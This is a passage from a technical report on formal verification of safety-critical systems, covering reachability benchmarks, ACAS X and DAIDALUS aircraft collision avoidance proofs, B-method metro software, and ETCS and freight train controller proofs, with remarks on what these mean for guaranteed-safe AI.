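|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no outside inputs | Heat in a block, 125,000 variables | 20 minutes (CORA) | Althoff and colleagues |
| Linear, uncertain inputs | Random systems, 5,000 variables | 27 seconds (CORA) | Althoff and colleagues |
| Linear with switching | Vehicle powertrain, 51 variables | 227 seconds (CORA), under 0.01 seconds (JuliaReach) | Althoff and colleagues |
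| Nonlinear | Power grid, 15 variables plus 27 that algebraic equations determine | 299 seconds (CORA) | Geretti and colleagues |

The heat problem is well suited to Bak and colleagues' shortcut because, as Althoff and colleagues describe it, the only uncertainty is the starting temperature of one warm region, between 0.9 and 1.1, and the question concerns a single point in the middle. The benchmark also has a version with a million variables, but neither of the two tools had a result at that size. The published maximum temperature at the centre is 0.030 on a mesh of 1,000 points, 0.012 with 125,000 and 0.010 with a million, so a tool could correctly verify the coarsest model and still be wrong about the physical block by a factor of three.

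The random systems are probably the best guide to what an ordinary user would get. Tool developers usually tune their settings for each benchmark by hand, but the competition server generates these problems afresh and places the unsafe sets right at the edge of the reachable set. JuliaReach had no results for random systems with 500 or more variables. These systems are still easy in one respect, because the generator makes every disturbance die away quickly, and errors die away with it. By contrast, a vibrating-beam benchmark with 2,000 variables has hardly any damping. JuliaReach took 4 seconds on it when the load on the beam was uncertain but constant, and more than 14 minutes when the load could vary over time.

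Systems that switch modes take far more computation to verify than their variable counts suggest. If the controller changes mode when the state crosses a boundary, only part of the enclosure may have crossed, so the tool has to split the set, follow both parts and merge them before repeated splitting produces too many sets. With two possible modes every 0.1 seconds, there are 1,024 possible sequences after one second. On a four-variable model of a spacecraft approaching a target, CORA took 11 seconds when the mission aborted at a known time and 239 seconds when it could abort at any time in the first four hours. Another tool, Ariadne, did not finish a nonlinear version because it had no way to merge the sets.

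The tools' performance varies widely on nonlinear systems. For the coupled oscillators, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds and DynIbex took 17 minutes, while Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time. CORA was the only tool to solve the power grid benchmark, and DynIbex covered half a second of the required five-second time horizon.

The tools' developers produced these results themselves and agree on the benchmarks, although an independent evaluation reran the code. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists only CORA and JuliaReach in the linear category, and the same two returned in 2026. The organizers try to choose problems that several tools can solve, so some tools may well be able to verify a larger nonlinear system with a helpful structure.

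For guaranteed-safe AI, the heat problem is the wrong precedent to hope for. A safety specification might concern only a few quantities, which would help, but a world model that includes people, markets and other software would be neither linear nor free of switching. The relevant rows of the table are therefore the ones with 51 and 15 variables. (Neural networks in the control loop bring problems of their own, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover them as a separate category.)

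### What a proof with symbols can do instead

The numerical tools need numbers for everything, and most of their results cover a fixed stretch of time. A theorem prover can leave quantities as letters. One of the nonlinear benchmarks shows how much this can matter. It models a chemical reaction between three substances with concentrations x, y and z:

x′ = −αx + βyz,  y′ = αx − βyz − γy²,  z′ = γy²

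Parts of the reaction run at very different speeds, which makes it hard to compute numerically. The benchmark sets three combinations of β and γ and requires the tools to enclose the sum x + y + z at time 40 to within 0.00001. The reachability tools took between 25 seconds and nearly two hours per combination. KeYmaera X needed 0.2 seconds for all three. In its proof, the right-hand sides of the equations add up to zero, so the sum never changes. This holds for any α, β and γ, any starting concentrations and unlimited time. However, the proof gives only the sum, while the enclosures also bound each concentration.

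When no such invariant is known, the prover loses its advantage. For the coupled oscillators and the enzyme model, KeYmaera X instead certified a Taylor model step by step. This took 54 million proof steps for the oscillators and 23 million for the enzyme model, but covered only the first 0.1 units of time, out of 7 and 20 respectively. The oscillator proof also required fixing a parameter that the benchmark leaves uncertain.

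Computers can find some invariants by themselves. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested KeYmaera X on 141 small nonlinear models, allowing at most a minute for each. It proved 85 without help, up from 59 a year earlier, and 101 with human-written proof scripts. The prover HHLPy, whose users supply the invariants, proved 103. For most of the rest, its developers had not found a suitable invariant.

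Another tool, PRoTECT, searches for a barrier certificate, a polynomial that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never rises above zero as the system evolves from a starting state. For the enzyme model, it found one in 4.4 seconds, which proves safety for unlimited time, more than the benchmark required. The certificate it found for the oscillators holds only to within a numerical tolerance. KeYmaera X can help here because it checks the arithmetic of a proposed certificate exactly (Mitsch, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2020, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*).

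Reachability tools can sometimes verify a system for unlimited time. For the line of vehicles, CORA's developers enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1% and showed that the system later came back inside the enlarged set. The tool had therefore already covered every state the system could reach after that. In effect it had computed an invariant, but this works only if the system settles down.

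### Splitting a system into parts

When memory and computing time rise exponentially with the number of variables, two small problems need much less of both than one large one. Chen and Tomlin use this for Hamilton-Jacobi grids. If a system of six variables consists of two independent systems of three, it needs two grids of a million points each, which take 8 megabytes instead of 4 terabytes. They then reconstruct the full solution exactly. The method requires that neither half influence the other. The engineer also has to combine the halves moment by moment, because a drone that is level with an obstacle at one time and directly above it at another has not hit it.

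Most systems are only partly separable, and ignoring a weak connection introduces error. The power grid verified with CORA could be split into two subsystems, but the engineers used the split only to estimate the linearization error. They kept the main computation whole because losing the information about how the subsystems interact would have caused a large error.

In dL, a proof about a system is split into proofs about its parts. Platzer reports a theorem that a property of the whole system can always be reduced to properties of its parts, but the theorem doesn't supply the facts about the parts needed for the reduction. Platzer adds that systems built from well-separated modules are easier to verify in practice.

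A line of a hundred cars in one lane has at least 200 state variables, more than any switching system in the table. Suppose an engineer proves that a car never hits the one in front as long as the front car never brakes harder than some limit B. If every car in the line stays within that limit, this proof covers all 99 neighbouring pairs. The method needs a condition stated in variables that neighbours share, and each car must meet it whatever the others do. The argument is simpler here because each car depends only on the one ahead. When two components each depend on the other meeting its condition, the engineer must rule out a circular argument, usually by showing that neither can be the first to violate its condition.

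The condition also has to be true of real cars. A car that hits a fallen tree stops much faster than its brakes could stop it, so the proof no longer covers the car behind.

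## What was proved about aircraft collision avoidance?

Engineers who verify cyber-physical systems have often used aircraft collision avoidance as a test case, because two aircraft can be modelled with far fewer variables than a line of a hundred cars and the property to prove is easy to state. They have mostly verified manoeuvres that they designed themselves. Symbolaris' *Verified Aircraft Collision Avoidance Maneuvers*, an overview of work by Platzer and others, includes a roundabout manoeuvre, in which two aircraft circle each other. The researchers' verification tool found a collision in a classical version of it, and they then proved that a version real aircraft can fly avoids collisions.

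ACAS X is a harder case. Its developers built it for airliners, and they did not design it to be easy to prove safe.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large passenger aircraft carry a device that tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The established system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), dates from the 1970s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started developing ACAS X to replace it. Both systems give only vertical instructions, such as "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "Do not climb". ACAS X has 16 such advisories for encounters with one other aircraft, the intruder, plus "Clear of conflict", which requires no action. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres)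 vertically.

The designers of TCAS wrote rules based on the geometry of flight paths. The designers of ACAS X instead wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft climb, descend and turn. They assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision. They also assigned a small penalty to each advisory, because pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. A computer then worked out the best action for every point on a grid of situations, producing a large table of scores. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring grid points, adjusts some scores for factors such as nearness to the ground, and issues the advisory with the highest score.

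So ACAS X has no equivalent of the car's test χ, which an engineer could use directly in a proof. Each table entry reflects a compromise between safety and disturbance, averaged over many possible futures.

### Proving a region instead of the table

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the ACAS X developers on FAA funding. They could not prove that ACAS X always prevents a near mid-air collision, because no advice helps two aircraft that are already too close to avoid each other. Instead, they defined a safe region for each advisory, the set of situations from which a pilot who follows it stays safe. They proved these regions correct before examining the table ACAS X uses to choose advisories.

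The model includes two aircraft and a pilot. The pilot responds to an ordinary advisory within five seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity (g/4) or more until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate. When ACAS X strengthens an earlier advisory, the pilot responds within three seconds and accelerates at g/3 or more. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The equipped aircraft also flies straight when seen from above, so the encounter can be studied in a vertical plane, and a formal proof confirms that this simplification loses no generality.

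Take an advisory to climb. A pilot can comply in many ways, but all of them keep the aircraft at or above the path of a pilot who does the bare minimum. It is therefore enough to check that one path. An intruder is in the safe region if, at every future time t,

|r − r_v t| > 500 feet  or  h < h_n(t) − 100 feet

Here r is the current horizontal distance to the intruder, r_v is the speed at which that distance shrinks, h is the intruder's height, and h_n(t) is the height of the minimally compliant aircraft after t seconds. Heights are measured from the equipped aircraft's starting height, in a frame that moves vertically with the intruder.

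The safe distance depends heavily on how the pilot is assumed to respond. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and close at 800 feet per second, and ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is at least 4,900 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, the safe distance is 8,900 feet. In the model's worst case, the pilot accelerates downward at g/3 during the delay. The aircraft then loses about 270 feet before it starts climbing at the advised rate, and the safe distance grows to about 24,300 feet. An airline could check such assumptions against its flight recorders, so they are testable in the sense that Li and colleagues ask for.

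A condition that must hold "at every future time" works in a proof but is impractical for a computer to check billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the boundary of each region by hand, as a sequence of parabola pieces and straight lines, and proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that these boundaries are equivalent to the original condition. Quantifier elimination could in principle have derived the boundaries from the condition, but not in a reasonable time.

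The main theorem has the same form as the one about the car. If every advisory passes the test for its safe region when ACAS X issues it, the aircraft never come within the forbidden distances, however many advisories follow. The theorem does not refer to the ACAS X lookup table, so it holds for any collision avoidance system that gives this kind of advice.

### What the comparison found

Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, height, speed, direction and previous advisory in the table for run 13, a development version of ACAS X. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed. They found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%) assuming that the pilot takes three seconds to respond, and 15.6 billion (2.4%) assuming an immediate response.

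The other 97.7% includes both points proved safe and points where no advisory passes. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts the latter separately, but only among the 196 billion points at which no advisory is yet in force. With a three-second delay and accelerations of up to g/3 during it, the comparison found 15.0 billion counterexamples and another 11.6 billion points where no advisory passed. By subtraction, the table's own advice was provably safe at roughly 86% of the points.

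A failed test does not mean that the aircraft would collide, because the theorem shows that passing is enough for safety but not that it is necessary. The model also assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second.

The comparison can also miss problems. It covers only the grid points, but an aircraft is almost always between them, and interpolation can produce an advisory in the middle of a cell that is the best choice at none of its corners. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight and assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

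They also suggest using the method on other systems that come out of optimization or machine learning, which would include much of AI. The approach does suit a controller that nobody can read, since the proof never looks inside it. But it worked here because a short formula captures safety and because the table has a finite number of entries, which a cluster of 480 processor cores could go through in about eight days. A general-purpose AI system is unlikely to offer either. (Researchers have trained neural networks to replace the table, which removes the finite list even here.)

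### An advisory that causes the danger

In one counterexample, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead, 1,200 feet higher, and descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance between them shrinks by 180 feet per second.

If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. They pass each other after about 22 seconds, with the equipped aircraft roughly 1,000 feet above the intruder, so neither is in danger.

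The table's advice in this situation is "Do not climb". If the pilot obeys immediately and levels off at g/4, the aircraft gains another 155 feet in the roughly six seconds this takes. The intruder keeps descending and, when the two pass, is 89 feet above the equipped aircraft's starting height. The vertical gap is then only about 67 feet, so following the advice has turned a safe crossing into a near mid-air collision.

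According to Jeannin and colleagues, a major cause was that the table estimated the horizontal timing of the encounter inaccurately, and the developers responded by improving that part of the system. It is less clear how much credit the proof deserves, because in the 2016 paper the researchers show a very similar case, also with "Do not climb", and write that the ACAS X team had found the same behaviour independently by simulation.

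### Advice that can be corrected later

The developers' main complaint was that the test was too strict. Early in an encounter, ACAS X often gives no advice or mild advice such as "Do not climb", and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Such early advisories fail because the test required each advisory to be safe forever. When the researchers turned counterexamples into simulated encounters for the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them with later advice.

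Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of regions for advisories that are "safeable", meaning safe now or still correctable by a later advisory. They considered the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could take until the second advisory takes effect, then checked the strongest climb from the lowest path and the strongest descent from the highest. If either avoids the intruder, the first advisory is safeable.

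This reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on what the pilot is assumed to do. Both extremes assume that the pilot takes five seconds to comply. The lower figure assumes almost no vertical acceleration in that time, and the higher one allows up to g/2, along with a more forceful response to the advisory itself.

The remaining cases are more worrying, because later advice may not be able to repair them. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly, at 90 feet per second. Both are descending, with 300 feet of vertical separation. The table's advice is to maintain the current descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest descent ACAS X can command is 2,500 feet per minute, which is not enough of an increase to get clear of the intruder, and a reversal to a climb would take effect too late. Advice to climb at the start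 would have avoided the intruder.

The researchers gave such encounters to the developers as stress tests. In 2015 the two groups were also discussing how to build the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance by checking each advisory in flight and replacing any that failed.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

In all these proofs the intruder flies straight, but a real intruder may not. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a two-player game. It uses differential game logic, an extension of dL in which each choice in the model belongs to one of the players. A proof must then show that the equipped aircraft has a winning strategy whatever the intruder does.

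The models limit how the intruder can move, since no strategy could save an aircraft from a more agile one that was trying to hit it. In one set of models, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration any number of times, but the acceleration can't exceed a limit c. In another, it can vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, but it can't turn back to chase the other aircraft.

In the vertical case, the pilot's winning strategy is to accelerate at g/4 + c, where c is the intruder's maximum acceleration. If the intruder can accelerate at g/8, for example, the pilot needs 3g/8. The pilot must allow for the worst case from the start because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. With this strategy, the gap between the aircraft grows at least as fast as it would with a passive intruder, so the safe region for a passive intruder still applies.

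This proof models the intruder more realistically than the 2015 theorem does, but the pilot less so. The 2015 theorem covers every way of obeying an advisory, whereas the game theorem shows only that the pilot has a safe response, so a pilot who obeys in some other way may not be safe. In the simplest vertical model, the strategy has the pilot keep accelerating at c even after reaching the advised rate, in case the intruder does the same, and the model sets no limit on the aircraft's climb rate.

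| Model | Pilot of the equipped aircraft | Intruder | What an advisory has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | Obeys at once, in any permitted way | Straight line, constant speed | Safety even if it stays in force forever |
| Delayed response | May accelerate either way, within a limit, before obeying | Straight line, constant speed | Safety even if it stays in force forever |
| Follow-up advisories | Obeys within upper and lower limits | Straight line, constant speed | Safety until a second advisory can take over |
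| Game, vertical | Plays the winning strategy | Any vertical acceleration up to c, constant closing speed | Either of the above, depending on the model |
| Game, horizontal | Plays the winning strategy | Any closing speed up to a maximum, no turning back | Safety even if it stays in force forever |

Every model in the table assumes exact measurements, a single intruder, and an equipped aircraft that avoids it only by climbing or descending. None lets the intruder manoeuvre horizontally and vertically at once. Follow-up advisories made the proofs much longer. The simplest game model took 163 proof steps and 18 seconds to check, while the one with follow-up advisories and an intruder that flies straight took 3,402 steps and 30 minutes. The proof that also let the intruder manoeuvre vertically took only 2,782 steps and 23 minutes, because experience with the earlier proof had helped the researchers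 find a more compact one. Cleaveland and colleagues proved their regions correct but did not run a new comparison with the ACAS X table.

### DAIDALUS and the meaning of "well clear"

ACAS X is a last resort. Long before it issues an alert, the rules of the air require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, but leave them to judge by eye what that means. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to make that judgment, so its software needs a numerical definition. César Muñoz and colleagues at NASA built DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) around one. Muñoz had earlier helped design two avoidance algorithms, KB3D and KB2D, and verify their geometry in PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover.

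In the definition for unmanned aircraft flying en route, two aircraft are no longer well clear when they are too close vertically and horizontally at the same time. Vertically the limit is 450 feet. Horizontally they are too close if they are within D = 4,000 feet of each other, or if they are on course to pass within that distance and the following quantity is 35 seconds or less:

(r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

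This is a modified time to collision. The plain version, r divided by the closing speed, stays large when two nearby aircraft approach each other slowly. Subtracting D² makes the modified time reach zero at 4,000 feet whatever the speed. The two aircraft closing head-on at 800 feet per second reach the limit at about 28,600 feet, somewhat before the 24,300 feet at which a climb advisory stops being safe for the slowest and clumsiest pilot in the ACAS X model.

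DAIDALUS predicts whether the aircraft will stop being well clear within a set time and shows the remote pilot which headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes would lead to a violation. The PVS proofs cover these algorithms and show, for example, that the detection algorithm finds a future violation exactly when one exists, provided both aircraft keep flying straight. The definition of well clear is also symmetric, so both aircraft reach the same conclusion from the same data. Like the early ACAS X models, DAIDALUS assumes a future path for the intruder, but it updates that path with each new measurement.

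The proofs don't directly cover the software, which is written in Java and C++. To check it, the NASA team runs the verified definitions inside PVS on a large set of encounters and compares the results with the software's output, allowing for small rounding differences. This can catch programming mistakes that the proofs would miss, but as a form of testing it gives less assurance than VeriPhy, which extends the proof to machine code.

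DAIDALUS has had more influence on standards than most verified software. RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, includes it as a reference implementation in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid equipment. Manufacturers can build on the code or compare their own products with it.

### Certification and use by 2026

Regulators in the United States and Europe allow ACAS Xa, the variant for ordinary airliners. The FAA's standard for it took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting new aircraft applications under the TCAS II standard. A later FAA presentation still listed no certifications of ACAS Xa. In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011*, as amended, requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either version 7.1 of the older system or ACAS Xa. The recitals of the 2025 amendment on EUR-Lex cite international standards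 that already allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative.

The published comparisons cover run 13, and the developers revised the table afterward. The safe regions still apply to later versions because the proofs don't refer to a particular table, but checking a later table requires repeating the comparison.

Unmanned aircraft follow separate rules. The European requirement excludes them, and a guide from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, notes that Xa and its companion Xo were the only ACAS X variants approved for European airspace when the guide was published. In the United States, Unmanned Airspace reports that a new FAA standard for detect-and-avoid equipment, based on the latest revision of DO-365, took effect on 26 February 2026. The standard gives manufacturers a route to approval, but it doesn't mean that any particular aircraft uses DAIDALUS. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pave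 the Way for Next Gen Collision Avoidance* (Ishara, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the FAA had successfully flown the detect-and-avoid functions of ACAS X on remotely piloted aircraft.

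## What was proved about trains, from Paris Metro Line 14 to ETCS?

Railways are well suited to safety proofs, partly because a train can stop. A stopped train is almost always safe (a fire in a tunnel is one exception), so engineers have a state to fall back on when something goes wrong. Two aircraft on a collision course have no such state, because they have to keep flying while they avoid each other. A train also moves in one dimension, so position and speed describe its motion, as they did for the car and the barrier. The railway keeps most other traffic off the track, and a single signalling system controls which train may go where, whereas an airliner has to avoid an intruder whose movements are uncertain.

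Trains need automatic protection because they stop slowly. A train at 50 m/s (180 km/h) that brakes at 1 m/s² takes 1,250 metres to stop, which is usually farther than a driver can see. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reviews 25 years of work at the French company ClearSy and describes the software involved. Automatic train protection on board works out where the train is and computes a braking curve from the slopes of the track. The curve gives the highest speed at which the train can pass each point and still stop in time, and the software triggers the emergency brake if the train exceeds it. An interlocking beside the track keeps two trains from occupying the same section.

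### Line 14 and the B method

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, which the metro's operator, RATP, had promoted. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), named after the project, presented the work as a successful large-scale use of B.

The computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised the B method, which rests on logic, set theory and arithmetic. A developer first writes a specification in terms of sets, then turns it into code through stepwise refinement, proving that each step respects the one before.

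Suppose the software has to choose a platform track for a train arriving at a terminus. The specification has a set called occupied and an operation that may return any track outside it. A computer program has no mathematical sets, so the developer next replaces the set with a list of true/false entries, one per track, and adds a linking condition that an entry is true exactly when its track belongs to occupied. The operation becomes a loop that reads the list from the start and stops at the first false entry.

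For each step, a tool called Atelier B generates small theorems called proof obligations. Here, the developer must prove that the loop ends, never reads past the end of the list, and returns a track that is not in occupied. The proof fails because the loop would run off the end if every track were occupied. The developer then has to add the condition that at least one track is free, and prove that the rest of the program calls the operation only when this is true.

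A refinement may remove choices that the specification left open, but it may not add any. The same principle let one proof about the car cover every controller that accelerates only when the test χ is true. In B, the refinement steps end in a program written in a restricted language without sets or quantifiers (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*). A translator then converts this program to an ordinary programming language, which for Line 14 was Ada.

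Lecomte and colleagues stress that the specification must differ from the algorithm. If a developer copies the algorithm into the specification, the proof only shows that the two match.

Line 14's software had more than 110,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. Abrial later put the number of proof obligations at 27,800, about 92% of which the prover handled automatically. The project dropped unit tests of this code, which run each procedure separately on sample inputs, because the proofs covered the procedures for all inputs. It kept the functional, integration and on-site tests.

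Lecomte and colleagues report that the remaining tests found no bugs after the proof was complete, and that none were found in more than twenty years of operation. The claim covers only the software written in B, and ClearSy has an interest in it because it develops Atelier B. Even so, this is a very good record for 86,000 lines of code.

### What the Line 14 proof left out

The proof showed that the software met its specification, but not that the trains would stop in time. Separate safety analysis had to establish how strong the brakes are, how steep the track is and what happens when hardware fails.

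The software side had limits too. A presentation from Atelier B (2001) limits the method to uninterrupted sequential code, and excludes real-time behaviour and the underlying system software. Lecomte and colleagues add that using B is not enough for software to reach SIL4, the highest safety level in the European railway standards. Developers also need a sound specification of the whole system and an analysis of how the hardware can fail.

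Users must also place some trust in the proof tool, because a false mathematical rule could let it accept a false theorem. In a typical train protection project, Lecomte and colleagues write, developers gave the prover about 3,000 extra rules. The tools proved 85% of these automatically, leaving roughly 450 for people to prove by hand.

The software also relies on data about the track. In *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, whose control software Siemens had proved in B. The proof assumed certain facts about the network's layout, which engineers had to check separately against the real data. Atelier B ran out of memory checking about 80 of these facts, so the researchers used ProB, which evaluates B formulas on concrete data.

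People used to check such data by hand. Lecomte and colleagues report that comparing 100,000 items with 1,000 rules typically took more than six months, and that a computer now does it in minutes once someone has formalized the rules. One rule requires every signal located in an interlocking's territory to appear in that interlocking's list of signals. An automatic check can find a signal missing from the list, but not a surveyor's error that is consistent across all the files. Still, these assumptions are much easier to test than those behind a world model for AI, because they form a finite list of facts about objects that rarely move.

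### B on later lines

Siemens adapted the Line 14 product for other cities. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes its use on New York's Canarsie Line, and Leuschel mentions the recent installation on Line 4 in Paris. The driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris, which opened in April 2007, used B for its trackside computers. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) gives the size of that software, and *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) gives figures for a much larger controller on an unnamed line.

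| Software | Lines of B | Lines of Ada | Proof obligations | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | Over 110,000 | 86,000 | 27,800 | 92% |
| Typical train protection project | 101,000 | Not given | 23,000 | 83% |
| Roissy shuttle | 184,000 | 158,000 | 43,600 | 92%, plus 5% with generic proofs |
| Controller described in 2017 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 160,000 | Most |

All four projects have about one proof obligation for every three to five lines of B, so the number of proofs has grown roughly in proportion to program size. This is far better than the exponential growth that limits reachability tools, partly because B splits the program into components and proves each operation separately. The line counts overstate the human effort. At Roissy, a tool generated 118,000 of the 184,000 lines by refining the abstract model automatically.

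The counts also vary by source. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 256,653 lines of B and 62,056 proofs for one of the two kinds of computer at Roissy. Its line count includes comments, but that does not explain the extra proofs.

Alstom's train control product Urbalis 400 also uses the B method. Lecomte and colleagues reported in 2020 that it equipped more than 100 metros, covering 1,250 km of line. Leuschel gives about 100 lines in 2024, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says a popular signalling system developed with B runs on more than 100. All three figures probably count the same product, so they are not evidence of growth. ClearSy's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022) claims that B guarantees emergency braking on more than 30% of the world's automatic metros.

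Since about 2012, engineers have also used a related language, Event-B, to examine the safety argument for whole signalling systems. ClearSy first considered one large model of a complete system, but such a model was complicated and still not detailed enough to show that the system was safe. For line 7 of the New York subway, its engineers instead wrote many small models, each a page or two long. Each model covers one part of the argument that trains cannot collide and lists the properties that part needs from computers, equipment and operating procedures. RATP now has this analysis done for all new automatic metro lines in Paris. It covers more of the physical system than a software proof does, but facts such as the minimum braking strength are still assumptions.

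### Movement authorities in ETCS

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common standard for main-line railways. Its central idea is the movement authority, a permission to travel as far as a stated point on the track. A trackside computer called the radio block controller sends movement authorities to trains by radio and extends them as the track ahead becomes free. In the variant the specification called Level 3, an authority can reach up to the moving train in front instead of ending at the boundary of a fixed section.

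Platzer and Quesel published a proof about this variant in *European Train Control System* (2009). They start from the lemma that trains cannot collide if each stays within its authority and no two authorities overlap. They therefore need to verify only one train and one radio block controller for the result to hold for any number of trains. The authority serves the same purpose as the shared condition in the proof about a line of cars, and it works better than a braking limit because the controller can leave space for a train that has stopped suddenly.

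In the model, an authority specifies a point e and a speed d that the train may not exceed beyond e. The speed d is zero if the train must stop, and positive if it only has to slow down, such as for a bridge or a tunnel.

Platzer and Quesel turned the official specification into a simplified hybrid program and found that it was unsafe as it stood. It did not fix when a train has to start braking or which new authorities the controller may send. They derived the missing conditions, where p is the train's position, v its speed and b its braking strength:

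- The train must always be able to slow down in time: v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p). When d is zero, this is the loop invariant from the car proof.
- A new authority (e, d) may replace an old one (e₀, d₀) only if d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀).
- The train must brake once the distance left is no more than (v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv), where A is its maximum acceleration and ε is the longest time between decisions. This is the car's test χ with a target speed added.

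The condition on new authorities doesn't mention the train's current speed or position, because radio messages can arrive late or not at all and the controller may not know either. Suppose a train has permission to pass e₀ at 40 m/s and the controller now wants it to stop at e. With brakes of 1 m/s², e must lie at least 800 metres beyond e₀. If both authorities end in a full stop, the condition reduces to e ≥ e₀, so the controller may extend an authority but never shorten it. (In an emergency it can tell the train to brake at once.)

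These conditions are exact, and Platzer and Quesel proved that breaking any of them allows a violation in the model. They point out that the 2002 version of the official specification did not state them, so a reader of it could not have checked whether a manufacturer's braking distance was sufficient. This doesn't mean real ETCS trains braked too late, since a manufacturer has to work out a braking distance anyway.

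They also proved that a train can reach any point on the track if the controller grants it the right movement authorities, so the conditions are not too strict for trains to run.

Two extensions made the physics more realistic. In one, a standard speed regulator chooses the acceleration. In the other, wind, friction and imperfect transmission can change the train's acceleration by up to u in the harmful direction. The only change to the formulas is that b − u replaces b and A + u replaces A. With b = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and one decision per second, a train at 50 m/s must start braking 1,325 metres before the point where it has to stop. If disturbances can reach 0.1 m/s², that distance is 1,473 metres.

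The basic safety proof took 153 steps and about four minutes in KeYmaera, without user help. The version with disturbances needed five user interventions, and the version with the speed regulator needed sixteen. All three proofs assume that the brakes reach full strength immediately, that the gates work and that the controller knows where the rear of each train is. The last assumption is false if carriages come loose and stay behind on the track.

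### Hybrid Level 3

Many trains cannot reliably confirm that they are still complete, so a pure moving-block railway is difficult to introduce. Hybrid Level 3 keeps the equipment that detects trains on fixed sections and divides each section into smaller virtual ones. A train that reports its position and confirms that it is complete can free the virtual sections behind it, but a train that cannot do so blocks the whole physical section.

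The difficult part is deciding the status of a virtual section after a lost message or an unreported train. Several research groups modelled these rules for a shared case study at a 2018 conference, many of them in Event-B. Leuschel and others wrote a B model that computes the status of each section, and ProB ran it directly in a 2017 field demonstration with real trains. These models cover which sections count as free but not braking, so they complement the hybrid proof by Platzer and Quesel.

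### An American freight train

Freight trains in the United States can be more than a mile long, and their air brakes act gradually because the pressure change has to travel through a pipe from car to car. The ETCS proof could account for this delay only by assuming weaker brakes. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (2022), Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer proved controllers safe under a more detailed model from the US rail regulator, which funded the work. The model includes slopes, curves, rolling and air resistance, and the build-up of braking force.

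Kabra and colleagues' simplest controller assumes that the train is always on the steepest permitted downhill slope and is not slowed by resistance or air brakes. It calculates stopping distance with the car's formula, adding the slope's pull to the acceleration and subtracting it from the braking strength. The controller is provably safe but makes trains stop too early, so they refined it one force at a time.

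The slope under the train in the next few seconds depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, and its speed depends on the slope. Kabra and colleagues avoid this circularity by first assuming the steepest slope, which gives a crude upper bound on speed. Since railways limit how quickly a track's slope can change, that bound gives a better bound on the slope, which gives a better bound on speed. Further rounds would tighten the result, but each one adds proof steps and improves the bounds less than the one before.

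Air brakes required splitting the motion into three cases: the brakes have reached full force, they will reach it before the train stops, or the train will stop first. This puts a second loop inside the main one. When the train is free to accelerate, the invariant for the inner loop consists of 14 formulas, compared with a single inequality for the car.

Resistance grows with both speed and speed squared, so the exact solution for the train's speed contains a tangent, which quantifier elimination cannot handle. Kabra and colleagues replace it with a polynomial approximation that is safe only while the engine could still speed the train up. The controller checks this condition and, when it fails, uses the formula that ignores resistance. To prove the approximation safe, they compare the real train with an imaginary one that always faces the worst slope and curve and is never slower than the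 real one.

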